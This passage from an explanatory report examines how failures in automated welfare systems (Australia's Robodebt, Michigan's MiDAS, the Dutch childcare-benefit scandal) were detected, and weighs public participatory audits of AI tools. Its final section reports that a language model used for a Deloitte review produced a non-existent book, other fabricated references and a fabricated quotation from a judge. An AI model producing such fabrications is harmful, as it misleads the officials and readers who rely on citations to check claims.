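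Outside lawyers wrote in a draft opinion in 2018 that averaging was not permissible, and the department left the opinion in draft. Two people then challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The department recalculated the first person's debt as zero, hoping to end the case. Records should include conceded cases for this reason. The first person's case still led the government's most senior legal adviser to advise that averaging could not prove a debt. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, five years after the first warning. It later repaid A$746 million and cancelled debts of A$1.75 billion.

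The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended creating a system to bring important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, publishing first-level decisions that affect policy, and improving the ways frontline staff can give feedback. It also suggested a body with the power to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted every recommendation, at least in principle.

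### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software decided who qualified for benefits and who had committed fraud. According to the union federation Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI "Robofraud" & Veterans Home*, MiDAS made its accusations without human oversight and sent them to obscure online message accounts.

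The first sign of a problem was a jump in fraud accusations when the system started (Boing Boing, 2016), since Michigan's unemployed were unlikely to have suddenly become less honest. Claimants were probably the first to know something was wrong, because each knew whether she had lied, but proving their innocence was much harder. Northern Express (2025) describes a woman who needed a year and a half to clear her name and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

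By April 2015 more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge. Michigan's auditor general found that judges sided with the unemployment agency in only 21% of cases that didn't involve fraud. In fraud cases the figure was 8%, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Managers could have recognized the problem from these figures without calculating standard errors.

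Open Minds turns the 8% into a "92% error rate" for the whole system, which doesn't follow, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than guilty ones. The appeals turned out to be a good guide, since a later review of fraud cases that the computer had decided found that 93% of the decisions were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). But the appeals alone couldn't have shown this, because the appeal figures would have been just as bad if most of the people who didn't appeal had been guilty.

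Local television ran a series of reports on the false accusations, and in autumn 2015 the agency said staff would start double-checking the computer's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). This came about two years after the jump in accusations, partly because of poor notices. The auditor general found that in 2014 the agency hadn't properly notified the people it accused, so they couldn't appeal in time, and the backlog delayed rulings on the appeals that were filed. Estimates of the number of people falsely accused range from 20,000 to 40,000, with the higher figure from Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020).

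### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The reversal rate on appeals might have reassured the Dutch tax authority about its childcare benefit decisions, because parents who appealed often lost. The authority paid the benefit in advance and checked the details later. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid a small part of the childcare cost herself, she could have to repay the benefit for the whole year. A missing receipt for €500 could leave her with a debt of €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

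The predictive model that used nationality as a sign of risk only helped choose which applications officials checked. As a result, some parents faced more scrutiny than others, but the size of their debts depended on the law and on officials who treated mistakes as fraud.

Parents and their lawyer were the first to notice the failure. In 2014 the Dutch tax authority stopped the benefits of families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, because it suspected the agency of fraud. The parents protested that they had done nothing wrong. The National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 of these families, called it disproportionately harsh in August 2017 and recommended compensation. A lawyer inside the tax authority had already recommended compensation in a memo in March 2017. Her superiors didn't follow her advice, and parliament didn't see the memo until 2020.

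Two MPs and journalists from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL kept asking questions until the government agreed to compensate the first families in late 2019. A parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The government resigned the following month.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit |
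|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Rule-based calculation | Automated decisions on fraud | Checks by officials, partly guided by a predictive model |
| First to notice | Government lawyers, in late 2014 | Probably claimants, from October 2013 | Parents and their lawyer, from 2014 |
| Main signal | 431 tribunal decisions that doubted averaged debts | A jump in accusations, then a backlog of 26,000 appeals | Protests from families at one agency, then the ombudsman's report |
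| Time before officials acted | Five years | About two years | About five years |
| Why it took so long | Officials withheld legal advice and ignored private rulings | Poor notices and slow appeals | Courts upheld the rule, and managers set aside internal advice |

In each country, somebody understood the problem early and told the authorities, as subpostmasters did with Horizon, so better technical tools would have done little to shorten these delays. Monitoring appeals would have helped most in Michigan and Australia, provided the figures went to someone outside the team that ran the system. In the Netherlands, a reviewer would have had to read what the parents were saying, because the results of their appeals seemed to support the authority.

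### Inviting the public to audit

People can appeal only after a system has harmed someone, but some researchers have invited members of the public to examine systems beforehand. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, asked 110 people to assess descriptions of 13 systems based on real government uses of AI, such as one that ranks applicants for public housing. Participants first watched a short video about bias in AI and read a worked example in which a fictional social worker assessed a hiring system. Each participant then assessed up to three systems, saying what the system might overlook, how serious a mistake would be, which groups it might harm and which group its designers should protect first.

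On a scale from one to five, participants rated the risk of a mistake at an average of 4.33 for an immigration fraud detector and 3.20 for a system for managing renewable energy. Their ratings rose only slightly with the severity that the researchers had assigned to each system. Each additional point on the researchers' five-point scale was associated with a 0.14-point increase in the participants' ratings, so the least and most severe systems would differ by little more than half a point.

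Participants were better at identifying some at-risk groups than others. Jackson and colleagues had listed the groups they expected each system to put at risk, and 81.5% of participants named at least one of them. On average, participants named 51.6% of the expected groups. They usually named race and national origin, but when age was on the list they named it 43% of the time, and when parents were, 29%. The one clear unfairness in the Department for Work and Pensions' own analysis of its advances model concerned age, so a panel like this might well have missed it. The list was the researchers' own judgement and nobody tested a working system, so a participant who named an unexpected group could have been right.

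*New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (University of Glasgow, 2026) describes how a team led by the university held workshops in which 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents examined two AI tools. One, SPARRA, predicts which patients in Scotland are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The other is a prototype that helps specialists assess the bond between young children and their carers. Participants easily identified possible problems, including some that the developers didn't seem to have considered. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston, 2026) adds that some of these were missing from existing lists of AI harms.

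They also wanted to record benefits as well as harms, and disliked having to mark everything as a pass or a fail. That is sensible for a tool like SPARRA, where the same high score could lead to useful early care for one patient and an unnecessary appointment for another.

Participants found it much harder to measure the harms. *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes three of the workshops on SPARRA in detail. Participants decided that the most important of seven harms was inaccurate scores for patients with little access to resources, which could delay a diagnosis. To measure this harm, they suggested comparing these patients' average score with everyone else's. They wanted to identify the patients by income or employment, but SPARRA's data includes neither.

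Even equal averages wouldn't have shown that the scores were accurate. Suppose 20% of poorer patients and 10% of other patients will need emergency care, and the model gives both groups an average risk of 10%. The model then underestimates the poorer patients' risk by half. To check accuracy, an analyst would have to compare each group's scores with its later admissions, as in the audits of differences between groups.

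The participants had still raised a problem that an analyst could miss. An analyst with the records could measure accuracy for any group but might never think to check patients who seldom see a doctor and so leave little data. Members of the public can name such harms, say which matter most and explain how people use a service, but they can't establish from a description or a workshop how often the system is wrong or which part of it is at fault. A department that invites them should have someone to turn their concerns into tests and report the results back to them.

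The priorities people report also depend on how they are asked. In Jackson and colleagues' study, 90% of participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but 49.5% agreed with another statement that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider needs and well-being. A department that asked only about the second statement could claim public support for ignoring hardship.

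Community groups can better estimate how often a system makes errors when they have their own records. *Community-led AI Audits* (Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum) describes a method the Eticas Foundation uses to audit AI systems with the people those systems affect. The auditors and the community choose a system, find out what data they can legally get, design the study, and collect and analyse the data. Community members may donate their own records or compare a system's predictions with what happened. For example, an advice charity with 400 clients' debt letters could recalculate every debt from payslips. This could prove that a fault exists and perhaps reveal its cause, but the charity couldn't tell how common the fault is among all claimants, because people who seek advice are more likely to have a problem.

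### Who takes part, and who pays

A few volunteers can't represent everyone a public service affects. Jackson and colleagues recruited through a website for paid research participants, who were mostly young and educated, and removed anyone who failed a short test about bias. Only five of the 130 respondents were immigrants or refugees, although an immigration system got the highest risk rating. The researchers found no significant link between respondents' backgrounds and their ratings, and suggest that discussion matters more than having participants who match the population. But with so few immigrants and refugees, they could hardly have detected such a link for that group.

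How much this matters depends on what the department wants to learn. One patient can reveal a real harm even if she is very different from the average patient. But if the department wants to know which of seven harms to fix first, the answer may depend on who takes part. The SPARRA researchers chose 12 participants from 96 candidates to include people from marginalised groups, which is a better way to find unfamiliar harms than choosing 12 at random. To set priorities, a department would need a larger group or a survey.

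The other objection is that public audits get ordinary people to do work that the government or a supplier should pay for. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues make this criticism of crowdsourced audits, which leave users to investigate a system and build a case alone. They propose that professional auditors do the technical work while the community helps to direct it. Their foundation carries out such audits, so they have an interest in recommending them, but this division of labour fits what the Glasgow workshops found.

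Paying participants is also fairly cheap. The SPARRA participants received £40 for each two-hour workshop. Twelve people came to the first, ten to the second and nine to the third, so the payments came to £1,240, not counting the researchers' time. The larger problem may be that organisations don't ask the people affected. In a survey for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32% of AI practitioners said that their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% involved such people. Those who consulted outsiders mostly showed them a prototype, after making the main choices. *WeAudit* (2025) warns that users who audit a system have much less power than its developers, who can ignore them.

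Appeals involve far more unpaid work than workshops do. Under the old Australian system, a compliance officer investigated discrepancies by asking employers for details. Under Robodebt, claimants had to do this themselves. A department can't pay everyone who appeals, but it can fund the advice charities that help them, and it can correct every affected case once a few people have proved the fault.

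### Readers who checked the references

Readers with no claim of their own sometimes find AI errors. In 2025 the Australian employment department published a review by the consultancy Deloitte, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The review examined the computer system that helps to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book didn't exist, and the review also contained other fabricated references and a fabricated quotation from a judge in one of the Robodebt court cases.

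Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and refunded part of its fee. The department said the substance of the review hadn't changed. That may be true, but the references were there to let readers check Deloitte's claims for themselves.

Rudge spotted the book because he knew the field, and anyone could then have confirmed the problem in a library catalogue. The department could have checked the references this way before it published the review, without knowing anything about welfare law. The corrected version listed 127 sources, down from 141. If the 14 that disappeared were all fabricated, an official who looked up 20 of the original references at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one fabrication.
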